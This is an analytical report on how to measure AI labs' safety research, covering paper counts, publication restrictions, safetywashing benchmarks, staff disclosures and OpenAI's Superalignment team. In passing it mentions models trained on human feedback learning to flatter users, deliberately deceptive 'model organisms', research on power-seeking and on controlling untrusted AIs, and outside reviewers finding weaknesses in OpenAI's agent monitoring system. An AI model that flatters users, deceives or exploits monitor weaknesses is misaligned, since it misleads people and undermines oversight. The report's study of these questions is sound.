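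Legal exposure is a bigger concern for research on products already in use. Detailed records of how people use a chatbot can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies keep such records private partly because they could become evidence in court. They found few company papers on these risks. With fractional counting, companies had 8 papers on misinformation and universities had 53. Across generative AI research as a whole, universities had only a little over twice as many papers as companies.

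But fear of lawsuits can't explain the whole pattern. On persuasion, flattery and similar effects on users, companies had 6 papers and universities 16, which is close to the usual ratio. Universities don't sell chatbots and so don't face these lawsuits, yet they also published little on the subject. They may lack the data, which the companies hold. The shortage of company papers also doesn't show that companies have unpublished ones, since a company afraid of what it might find can avoid doing the research.

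The most ordinary reason safety research goes unpublished is that writing a paper takes work, whatever the topic. This especially affects small projects, failed experiments and methods built for one particular model. The two alignment blogs partly solve this problem because a post takes less work. They do little about the other reasons, since a dangerous or commercially valuable finding is just as sensitive in a blog post.

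### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of a lab tightening its publication rules. Seven current and former scientists cited by the Financial Times in April 2025 described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), papers on generative AI that the company considers "strategic" have to wait six months, and researchers often have to persuade several members of staff that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, the Google research on which modern language models are based.

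Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays the researchers' claims that the company also held back work because of what it revealed, including work in which Google's own models performed worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Research on a model's weaknesses is often safety research, so the restrictions probably affect some safety papers as well as capabilities research. The accounts of seven insiders are good evidence that the rules became stricter, but weaker evidence of how many safety papers the rules stopped. The three articles all rest on the same investigation, so they don't corroborate one another.

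A fixed publication delay lowers a lab's yearly count only temporarily, whereas a ban lowers it for as long as the ban lasts. Suppose a lab finishes one safety paper a month and in January starts holding each paper for six months. It publishes nothing until July and only 6 papers that year. From the next year on it publishes 12 a year again, although each is six months old. A fall in one year's count can therefore come entirely from the delay.

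Google DeepMind's figures in the index fell until 2025, then picked up in the first five months of 2026 to a pace of about 17 papers a year. This pattern is compatible with an embargo on strategic papers, but the numbers are too small to show that an embargo was the cause, and nobody outside the company knows which safety papers it classed as strategic.

Google DeepMind published far fewer AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, which is consistent with the account of stricter publication rules. Strauss and colleagues offer another explanation, that the company was turning from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini, Google's main AI product. Researchers who work on a product may have less to publish even if nobody stops them. Universities also published less in 2024, which Google's rules can't explain. Part of the fall may come from gaps in the data for recent papers.

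The restrictions seem to have lasted. In a discussion of OpenAI's new blog, one commenter said Google's internal publication restrictions were an obstacle to starting something similar at DeepMind. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cited a July 2026 Financial Times report that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy. Over the previous year, Google had reassigned most of the scientists who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The report is about jobs, not publication rules. But if those scientists now work on things that Google keeps secret, DeepMind will publish less natural science, and safety papers will make up a larger share of its publications even if it does no additional safety research.

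### Equal counts from unequal work

Paper counts can hide a large gap in safety research between labs that publish different shares of their work. If an imaginary Lab A publishes 30 of its 40 safety projects and Lab B publishes 30 of its 100, their paper counts are equal, although Lab B did 2.5 times as many projects.

Dividing a lab's number of papers by its publication rate, which is 75% for Lab A and 30% for Lab B, gives the number of projects it completed. But outsiders don't know the rates, and they can't assume the rates are similar, given how much labs differ in their topics and internal rules.

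They also can't tell whether a low rate reflects well or badly on a lab. Lab B might withhold 70 projects to avoid helping attackers, or because the results would embarrass it.

Secrecy about capabilities research creates the opposite error, making safety look like a larger share of a lab's research than it is. Labs have strong commercial reasons to hide a better way of training models and fewer reasons to hide a study of how models deceive people.

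A hypothetical lab completes 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects. It publishes 60% of the safety projects and 10% of the capabilities projects, which gives 12 safety papers and 8 capabilities papers. Safety therefore makes up 60% of its papers, three times its 20% share of projects.

The size of this error depends only on how the two publication rates compare. If S and C are the numbers of safety and capabilities projects, and p and q are the shares of each that the lab publishes, then:

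published safety papers ÷ published capabilities papers = (S ÷ C) × (p ÷ q)

In the example, S ÷ C is 0.25 and p ÷ q is 6, so the lab publishes 1.5 safety papers for every capabilities paper. If a lab published both kinds at the same rate, p ÷ q would be 1 and safety's share of its published research would match safety's share of all its research, even if the lab published very little.

The same formula shows roughly how far off a real figure could be. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, 15.1% of the companies' generative AI papers were about safety and reliability. If the companies were twice as likely to publish that work as their other research, its true share of their research would be about 8%. If they were ten times as likely, it would be just under 2%. Both multiples are guesses, and the resulting estimates differ more than fourfold.

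A commenter on Finke's analysis argued that what matters is how much of a lab's research on its most advanced language models is about safety, and that labs publish too little of that research for anyone to tell from public data. Finke had expected labs to publish at least the successful results after about six months. The commenter replied that labs rarely share research that improves their best models, although many still publish safety work that is commercially useful.

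Safety's share of a lab's publications can't show its share of the lab's research unless the publication rates for safety and other work are also known. Changes in the published share are also hard to interpret when a lab has changed its publication rules, as Google DeepMind has.

### Safe Superintelligence and the meaning of a zero

A count of zero is the hardest to correct, because dividing zero papers by any publication rate still gives zero projects. Z.ai has no papers in the index, but the Future of Life Institute credits it with some safety research built into its products. Z.ai also told the institute that it has an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. This is some evidence of uncounted safety work, though part of it is self-reported.

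The extreme case would be a company devoted to safety that published nothing. Safe Superintelligence comes closest in its stated purpose. *Ilya Sutskever Has a New Plan for Safe Superintelligence* (Vance, 2024) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, launched the company as a research lab. The company presented a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, as its only goal and product. On that description, its safety share is 100%, since all its research is meant to build a safe system. The description also does not separate safety research from capabilities research, so the company has a commercial reason to keep all of it secret.

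The index leaves out Safe Superintelligence because the institute chooses companies mainly for the capable models they have deployed, so treating the company's absence as a score of zero would be a mistake. But if a thorough search found no safety papers from a company of this kind, how much would that show?

How much a count of zero safety publications reveals about a lab's research depends on how likely the lab is to publish its results. Suppose a lab completes 20 safety projects and decides separately whether to publish each one, with a 30% chance of publication. The chance that it publishes none is 0.7^20, or less than one in a thousand, so a count of zero would be strong evidence that a lab with this publication rate had not completed 20 projects. If the chance of publication is 2% per project, the chance of a zero rises to about 67%. If the lab's policy is to publish nothing, a zero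 is certain and gives no evidence about whether the lab has done any safety research.

If a company publishes no safety research, its other publications help show whether secrecy is the reason. If it publishes freely on capabilities, secrecy is a poor explanation, since safety research is usually less commercially sensitive. If it publishes nothing at all, outsiders need other evidence.

The most direct evidence would come from giving outside reviewers access to a company's unpublished work. Anthropic's safety policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they assess whether the omissions were justified. In 2026, OpenAI let one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spend three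 weeks testing the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses and also confirmed that the system existed. A secretive company could likewise let reviewers inspect its safety research and confirm how much there is, without making the findings public.

A promise to publish safety results by a set date, such as within two years, would also help, because outsiders could check whether the company kept it. They have no such check if the company says only that the work is confidential. Former employees can provide information too, as they did for Google DeepMind, though a small company may have few of them, and they may be bound by confidentiality agreements. Once a company releases a model, anyone with access can test how it behaves. Until then, if a company publishes nothing and admits no reviewers, outsiders can't tell whether it has many safety projects or none.

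## When capabilities research is counted as safety research

Secrecy makes a lab's count of safety papers too low, but misclassification makes it too high. Some papers classed as safety research do more to make AI systems useful than to make them safe. Safetywashing means presenting progress in capabilities, or ordinary product work, as progress in safety. It can happen without intent to deceive, because researchers disagree about where safety research ends.

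### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known technique on the border between safety and capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It usually has four steps:

1. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and people choose the one they prefer.
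3. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices.
4. They adjust the first model's weights so that it gives answers the reward model scores highly.

Delaney and colleagues trace the technique to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic) and four others. It addresses a safety problem, which is that people struggle to write down exactly what they want. A system that pursues an incomplete goal may sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out, as King Midas got the golden touch he asked for and could no longer eat. With human feedback, developers don't have to spell out the goal, because the system learns it from people's choices.

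The same training made chatbots worth paying for. A model that only predicts text may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. After training on human feedback, it is more likely to attempt an answer. It also becomes less likely to insult users or explain how to commit a crime, provided that the people comparing answers reject those that do. A single round of training makes the product both better and safer, so a paper that improves the method could reasonably be counted as either capabilities or safety research.

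A capabilities paper counted as safety research can describe a method that makes a model less safe in some respects. Strauss and colleagues cite research finding that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that flatters their views to a correct one. A model trained on those preferences may learn to flatter.

### What the labs' safety papers were about

Delaney and colleagues sorted their 80 papers into nine topics. They added two topics on which they found no papers from the three labs. They also judged whether research on each topic would make a company's products more useful:

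| Topic | Papers | Aim of the research | Expected gain in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Train models on people's judgements, even for tasks people struggle to assess | Large |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand | Indirect, through better understanding of models |
| Robustness | 10 | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | Yes, especially for high-stakes uses |
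| Safety evaluations | 9 | Test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | Possible, through lessons about improving models |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Detect and reduce attempts by models to gain power | None, and possibly a loss |
| Honest AI | 3 | Make models report what they have learned accurately | Large |
| Safety by design | 2 | Find safer alternatives to today's way of building AI | Unlikely in the near future |
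| Unlearning | 2 | Remove dangerous knowledge from models | Little |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Build small models that misbehave on purpose, in order to study them | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | Yes |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Prevent harm from a model even if it is misaligned | Little |

Human feedback accounts for 39% of the papers. A sceptic who considers all of it product work would exclude it, leaving 49 papers across the three labs. Interpretability would then be the largest topic, with its share rising from 24% to 39%.

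How much each lab would lose depends on how many of the 31 feedback papers it wrote. A lab with 40 of the 80 papers, including 21 on feedback, would keep 19 of the remaining 49, so its share would fall from 50% to 39%. A lab that specialised in interpretability would do better. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, though the 17 probably predates a correction to their data, since their final total is 19. Those 12 papers make up 15% of the full list but 24% of the list without feedback papers. Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote at most seven interpretability papers between them, so their remaining papers would have to come mostly from other topics.

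But leaving out the whole category excludes too much. It includes research on debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person decides who is right. Delaney and colleagues consider debate too undeveloped to help with current products. The category also includes experiments in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, to prepare for a time when people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But a reader familiar with Google DeepMind's work complained that the category included almost any paper that mentioned aligning a model after its initial training. A fairer count would therefore be between 49 and 80.

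### Why labs favour some topics

Delaney and colleagues assessed each topic against the three incentives of reputation, regulation and usefulness. Human feedback does well on all three because it makes a chatbot less likely to embarrass its maker, helps prevent output that the law may prohibit, and improves the product.

Research on model organisms does badly on all three. News that a company has deliberately built a deceptive model could alarm the public. The results could strengthen the case for regulation or help someone sue the company for negligence by proving it knew of a danger. They also teach developers little about making better products. Delaney and colleagues credited Anthropic's researchers with pioneering this work and thought the company might continue it despite the incentives against it. Such a paper is better evidence of commitment than one on human feedback, because a lab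 that did not care about safety would have little reason to publish it. However, only one of the 80 papers was on model organisms.

The incentives behind safety evaluations are more mixed. Governments increasingly require companies to test their models, so companies need good tests. Companies may also want to design the tests themselves so that they can choose ones that look rigorous but are easy to pass. A paper presenting such a test would still add to the company's publication count.

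Of the 80 papers, 72 are on topics where Delaney and colleagues saw at least a possible gain in usefulness. Their analysis doesn't explain every count, though. Multi-agent safety would be useful to companies that sell AI agents, yet it has no papers. This may be because blame is hard to assign when several companies' systems cause harm together. The search also missed relevant work, including Melting Pot, a set of tests that Google DeepMind developed for cooperation between AI systems. Honest AI would also be valuable but has only three papers, and companies may be leaving some of that research unpublished.

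These figures are more than two years old, and the same gaps appear across the wider field. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference tracker, which covers researchers everywhere up to mid-2026, only five are on model organisms and nine on control. Alignment training and scalable oversight, the tracker's nearest equivalents to human feedback, make up 27% of its papers, compared with the labs' 39%, although the two sources define their topics differently.

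### Testing safety benchmarks against general ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to use measurement to settle arguments about the boundary between safety and capabilities research. They examined benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, to find out whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the idea came from Dan Hendrycks, who also advises xAI.

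Their method has four steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary tests of ability. The team used 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.
2. Rescale the scores so that each test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise the tests with the widest spread of scores would dominate.
3. Find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. A model's capabilities score is the sum of its rescaled test scores, each multiplied by the weight for that test.
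4. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety benchmark, and measure how closely the two rankings agree.

For 26 chat models, this single combination captured 70.8% of the variation in the ability tests. For example, a small Qwen model scored −7.56 and a large Mixtral model scored 4.85.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, its formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

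Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on capabilities and 1, 2, 4 and 3 on a safety benchmark. The ranks of two models differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and reversed rankings give −100%.

Ren and colleagues arranged every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. Their results for chat models include:

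| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on scalable oversight | 77.7% |
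| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on a model's safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

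The average correlation between pairs of ability tests was 67.5%, so several of the safety benchmarks track general ability about as closely as the ability tests track one another. Ren and colleagues estimated that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined have this problem. They found similar results when they compared the benchmarks with the computing power used to train each model. A lab could raise its scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a bigger model, then announce an advance in safety.

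MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most for the argument about human feedback, because both measure how well a model satisfies people's preferences. People prefer competent answers, so a more capable model tends to score higher. This supports the sceptic's case for discounting some of the 31 feedback papers, but it doesn't show how many to discount.

Ren and colleagues also give an example of a lab misusing a benchmark. BBQ, a test for bias, has questions that leave out the information needed to answer them, so a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. Other versions of the questions include it, so they largely test reading comprehension. Scores on the complete questions have a correlation of 76.8% with capabilities, compared with −37.3% for the incomplete ones. BBQ's makers intended the complete questions only for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported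 scores on them as a measure of safety.

### What the correlations can and cannot settle

A high correlation means that comparing models on the benchmark is mostly comparing their general ability. The property can still be important, and a study that uses the benchmark isn't necessarily capabilities research. For example, the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches reality, combines errors in confidence with a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across different language models, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%. But a researcher who tries two methods on the same model can use it to find out which one gives better-judged confidence.

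Researchers could therefore agree to compare safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such a rule would last. They point to research on image recognition, where early studies used measures that controlled for general ability and later studies gradually stopped using them.

A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good either, since a badly designed test can also be unrelated to ability. Strongly negative correlations need careful interpretation too. The biosecurity test correlates with ability about as strongly as ETHICS does, but negatively, because more capable models know more about biology. It is hard to use for safetywashing because bigger models usually score worse. It also shows why progress in capabilities can't simply count as progress in safety, because the same improvement that makes a model more truthful may make it more helpful to someone building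 a weapon.

Some safety researchers would object that today's high correlations are weak evidence about the dangers that worry them. A model's abilities may carry over to a new situation while its intended goals do not, leaving a capable system that pursues the wrong thing. Ren and colleagues reply that if this danger persists as models improve, the current alignment benchmarks fail to capture it. That is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't settle whether research on the danger itself is worthwhile, and such research might not use any of these benchmarks.

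The method also covers only some of the research that appears in paper counts. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, which includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. That was the second-largest topic among the labs' papers. Their results come from models available by 2024, and correlations can change. They suspect, for instance, that one older test of resistance to misleading questions measured something distinct in earlier models but later came to track general ability. They recommend that developers repeat the analysis regularly, and the 2024 figures need rechecking before anyone applies them to 2026 models.

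Ren and colleagues describe three reasons capabilities work gets labeled as safety research. Companies want to appear responsible, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. Readers also tend to assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety research. This assumption is a particular problem for paper counts, because a lab can make a capabilities paper look like safety research by having its safety team publish it.

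### Harms from products already in use

Strauss and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint. They accept alignment as safety research but object that companies concentrate on alignment and pre-release testing and neglect what happens once people use the models. A model can behave differently inside a product, where it has different instructions, tools and filters. A business that builds on the model may have to add its own safeguards, and Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how well this works. Only four papers in their database dealt with moderation and filtering.

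A search of titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas of concern, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright, matched 67 company papers after fractional counting. That was about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers. The figure for universities was 6%, so they neglect these areas too. More than a third of the matching company papers were about accuracy, meaning hallucinations and coding errors. Companies had 24 papers on accuracy and universities had 28, even though universities published more than twice as much overall. On finance, companies had 9 and universities had 36. Accuracy research also improves the product most directly, so this pattern fits the idea that commercial incentives shape what companies publish.

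The 4% figure is only a rough guide, however. The search for medical papers used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper on diagnosis that contained none of them. The searches also returned many papers that had nothing to do with safety, and only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety and reliability research.

Strauss and colleagues blame a preoccupation with existential risk as well as commercial incentives. A lab that is committed to safety may still neglect research on misleading medical advice because it believes AI could kill everyone and considers that danger more urgent. The lab would lose no credit for this choice in the AI Safety Index, which counts only work on extreme risks, but it would score lower in a count focused on products in use.

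### Whether useful research should count

A safety method can both reduce risk and increase sales, so counting only papers with no commercial benefit could prevent safetywashing but would also exclude useful safety research. This rule would leave at most eight of the papers that Delaney and colleagues listed, those on power-seeking, safety by design, unlearning and model organisms. It would exclude research that helps a model resist attempts to extract instructions for making weapons, because customers also want robust products. It would also exclude interpretability, because understanding a model may help its developers improve it.

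Ren and colleagues propose a more sensible test: whether the work improves safety by more than it improves a model's other abilities. A method that made a model much harder to misuse would count even if it also made the model slightly more helpful, but a larger model that happened to score better on ETHICS would not. This test is harder to apply to a list of papers, because someone has to know how each method affects both safety and ability.

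A useful paper that passes this test may still be weak evidence of its lab's commitment. If 90% of labs that care about safety would publish a certain kind of paper, and 80% of labs that don't care would also publish it, the paper should hardly change anyone's opinion of the lab. If the figures were 50% and 5%, the paper would be strong evidence that the lab cares, even though half of the labs that care would not have written it. Research on human feedback is probably closer to the first case, and research on model organisms to the second. A funder who wants to know how much safety research exists should therefore count useful work, while a job seeker who wants to know what a lab would sacrifice should give that work less weight.

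### How language models sort borderline papers

When a language model sorts papers by their abstracts, the result depends on how researchers describe their work, whether or not their findings support the description. If a team adds a sentence on safety to an abstract about a better training method, the model may class the paper as safety research. People who skim abstracts can make the same mistake, but a program repeats it across thousands of papers.

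The instructions can also settle borderline cases in advance. Strauss and colleagues told their model that alignment includes making AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless". A paper that only makes a chatbot more helpful could qualify under that wording. Their definition of testing and evaluation includes performance benchmarking, so a test of pure ability might qualify too. The model also had to put each paper in a single category, so the results don't show that some papers belong in two.

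When a question is vague, a language model's answer can depend on how hard researchers press for one. Strauss and colleagues used two models to estimate what share of the testing papers dealt substantively with products in use. The estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%, and both models left many papers unclassified. When the researchers pressed for a classification, one of the models, Claude, assigned most of its unclassified papers to work done before release. The main classification would also be difficult to repeat exactly, because the study names three different OpenAI models in its descriptions of the process.

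Human review catches some errors. Delaney and colleagues sorted the papers in their sample by hand and used a language model as a check. The model put a paper about how to define an agent under interpretability, but the team put it under safety by design. They acknowledged that some papers have no clearly correct category. This kind of review is feasible for 80 papers but not for the 55,794 in the conference tracker.

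Adding up the model's probabilities instead of rounding each one would help with large collections. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* rounds them, so it would count ten titles that are each 60% likely to be about safety as ten safety papers, while adding up the probabilities would give six. The conference tracker rates how central safety is to each paper on a seven-point scale, so users can raise the threshold and see which labs lose the most papers. Its makers also considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but decided against it because language models did this poorly and even people's judgements could contradict one another.

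## How safety staff are counted, and what a headcount leaves out

Unlike a paper count, a headcount can include people whose research is never made public. But someone still has to decide which jobs count as safety work and which as product work. Only the labs know what each employee does, so outsiders depend heavily on what the labs choose to report.

### Who counts as safety staff

The Future of Life Institute defines safety staff fairly narrowly in the company survey behind its AI Safety Index. It asks about teams that focus mainly on technical AI safety research, such as scalable oversight, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, and requests each team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time equivalents. It tells companies to include only researchers and research engineers, and to count each person once, under their main team. Companies are also asked to distinguish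 immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), from more fundamental research.

Many other employees also reduce risk. Content moderators catch people who misuse a product, security staff protect the model weights from theft, and policy staff help write the safety framework. Some jobs are hard to classify. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) described moving from a grant-making foundation to a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. How a model behaves is central to alignment, but a strict reader of the survey question might not count a philosopher as technical staff.

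Teams with another main purpose can also do safety work. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba's Qwen team and a separate security team share responsibility for safety. A company organised like this could have dozens of people working on safety and still truthfully report that it has no safety research team.

Here is an imaginary lab with 2,000 employees:

| Group | People | Running total |
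|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 20 | 20 |
| Red-teamers, who attack models to find weaknesses, and other testers | 15 | 35 |
| Engineers who build filters and block jailbreaks | 35 | 70 |
| Content moderators | 70 | 140 |
| Security staff | 40 | 180 |
| Policy and governance staff | 20 | 200 |

This lab can truthfully report either 20 or 200 safety staff, depending on how it counts them. Suppose another 30 people on its capabilities teams each spend a fifth of their time on safety. They would add 30 to a list of names and 6 to a count of full-time equivalents. They would add nothing under the survey's rule, because safety is not the purpose of their main team.

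The safety share of staff also depends on which total it is measured against. The 20 alignment researchers make up 1% of the lab's 2,000 employees, but 5% of its research staff if it has 400 researchers. If the lab then hires 2,000 salespeople, the share of all employees halves even though the research hasn't changed. The share of research staff is therefore more informative about priorities, but calculating it requires the total number of researchers, another figure that labs rarely publish.

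### What the labs disclose

Three editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index have included the question about safety teams. *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) contains the first set of answers. Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) returned the survey for that edition, according to the institute's list of respondents. Five companies returned it for each of the December 2025 and July 2026 editions.

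| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mentions several teams, no number | Names teams, no number | Names teams, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey | Names teams, no number | Names teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey | Blank | Blank |
| Meta | No survey | No survey | Names teams, no number |
| xAI | 3 FTEs, plus 1 on product safety | Blank | No survey |
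| Z.ai | Confidential | 20 to 30 | More than 10 |
| DeepSeek | No survey | No survey | No survey |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not covered | No survey | No survey |
| Mistral | Not covered | Not covered | No survey |

The institute had 24 opportunities to learn the size of a company's safety teams but obtained three figures. None came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the labs readers most want to compare.

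Z.ai's two numbers describe different groups, so they don't show a cut in safety staff, even though the second is at most half the first. The December answer covered an evaluation team, a safety team and a post-training team. Post-training turns a raw language model into a usable product, so some of those people were probably doing ordinary product work. The July 2026 answer covered only a "Safety Center", which works on jailbreak prevention, filters and similar product safeguards. The only number from 2026 therefore describes a team that does none of the fundamental research the question gives as its main examples.

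xAI's answer from July 2025 was the most exact of all, and xAI is the only American company to have given a number. Four people is a small staff for a frontier lab, and anyone who saw the answer could point that out. Nobody can say the same of a company that leaves the box empty. Taking part in the survey counts toward a company's grade, yet a participant can evidently skip the question about staff. A lab with an embarrassing number has every reason to skip it. A lab with a respectable number has less to hide, but it may still not want to show competitors how it divides its researchers.

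Labs have occasionally released staffing figures. Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind wrote in August 2024 that their safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. By then, the team was about 90% larger than at the start of 2023. They did not give a starting size, so the team could have grown from 10 people to 19 or from 100 to 190.

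### Estimates from outside

People outside the labs have made their own estimates. One from September 2025 puts the whole field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. For the 2025 estimate, the author used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites, judged how many people at each worked on safety, and added up the numbers.

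The technical list gives Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. These 90 people would be about one in seven of the 620 at organisations still active in 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50, would have more technical safety staff than any company.

The figures for individual labs are rough guesses. An estimate of 15 safety staff at OpenAI would leave about two people for each of the seven safety subteams and projects it listed in its December 2025 survey answer. The estimate is probably too low, although the subteams could instead be tiny and overlapping. The list of estimates also includes one organisation twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other.

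One reader, an academic, pointed out that the method counts people at organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out university researchers who work on the same problems without using the label. The academic also suggested looking for missing organisations among Chinese research institutes. Another reader, a researcher at one of the listed institutes, said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the risks in question, and asked why the non-technical list included Google DeepMind but not other frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The author accepted much of this criticism and promised to add more of these labs. The list now includes OpenAI but not Anthropic or xAI. Part of the apparent growth since 2022 may also reflect a more thorough search.

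Such an outside estimate is almost useless for comparing labs. A difference of 25 people between Anthropic and OpenAI could easily disappear if someone inside either company did the counting.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that a lab can have serious internal problems even when its safety staff look impressive from outside. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had a four-year goal of solving the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then give that system enough computing power to do most of the remaining research.

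The announcement also said that OpenAI would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this problem over the four years. That was a much stronger promise than a number of jobs, because chips were scarce and those used for alignment could not be used to train or run products.

But many people forget that the promise applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company went on to acquire far more. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, so it had to give alignment 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company used 50 units in the first year and 500 in the fourth, alignment's share would fall from 10% to 1% even if OpenAI kept its promise. The wording also didn't rule out leaving nearly all of the 20 units to the last year.

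In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had not delivered even this. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that its allocation never came close to 20%. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI published no figures to confirm or refute them. Leike supported their account in part when he left the company that month, writing publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement is good evidence of a shortage because he had led the team and made the complaint under his own name, but he gave no percentage.

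Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other, and OpenAI dissolved their team the same week, less than a year after announcing it. A team led by a co-founder would normally have a powerful advocate, but Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman had returned within days. The team had therefore probably lost much of its influence months before OpenAI dissolved it.

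In August 2024, Sharon Goldman reported in Fortune an estimate of OpenAI's safety staff losses by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the company that spring. He said that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and that only about 16 remained. He thought those who left had given up one by one, without coordinating.

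Kokotajlo knew many of these people, but by then he was a critic of the company and was estimating from outside. His departure suggests he took the matter seriously. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares that made up, by his account, about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares.

Kokotajlo's figures imply a loss of 47%, but only among people working on AGI safety. If a broader definition had given OpenAI 200 safety staff, the same 14 departures would have been a 7% loss. Longterm Wiki's *AI Lab Safety Culture* says that around half of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024. If that figure comes from Kokotajlo, it omits his restriction to AGI safety, and without that restriction it means much less.

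### OpenAI's account and what came later

OpenAI described dissolving the team as a way to bring safety into more of its research. The company said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups, Bloomberg reported at the time. Altman replied to Leike's criticism by agreeing that OpenAI had much more to do.

OpenAI also disputed what it had promised, telling US senators in a July 2024 letter that the 20% had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. In the original announcement, OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but said that many teams would contribute, which gives this reading some support. But safety efforts across the company could include almost anything that makes a product more reliable, so OpenAI could keep its promise partly by relabelling existing work.

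John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research after Leike and left for Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to technical work, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment. This conflicts with Leike's account, though both men had led the same area within a few months of each other. They may have judged different things, since leaders can fund a new group after refusing chips to an old one. Schulman also had reason to be polite if he was leaving on good terms.

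More changes followed:

- In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for such systems. Miles Brundage, who had led that work, left.
- In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a group of six or seven people who explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, and OpenAI called the change routine reorganisation.
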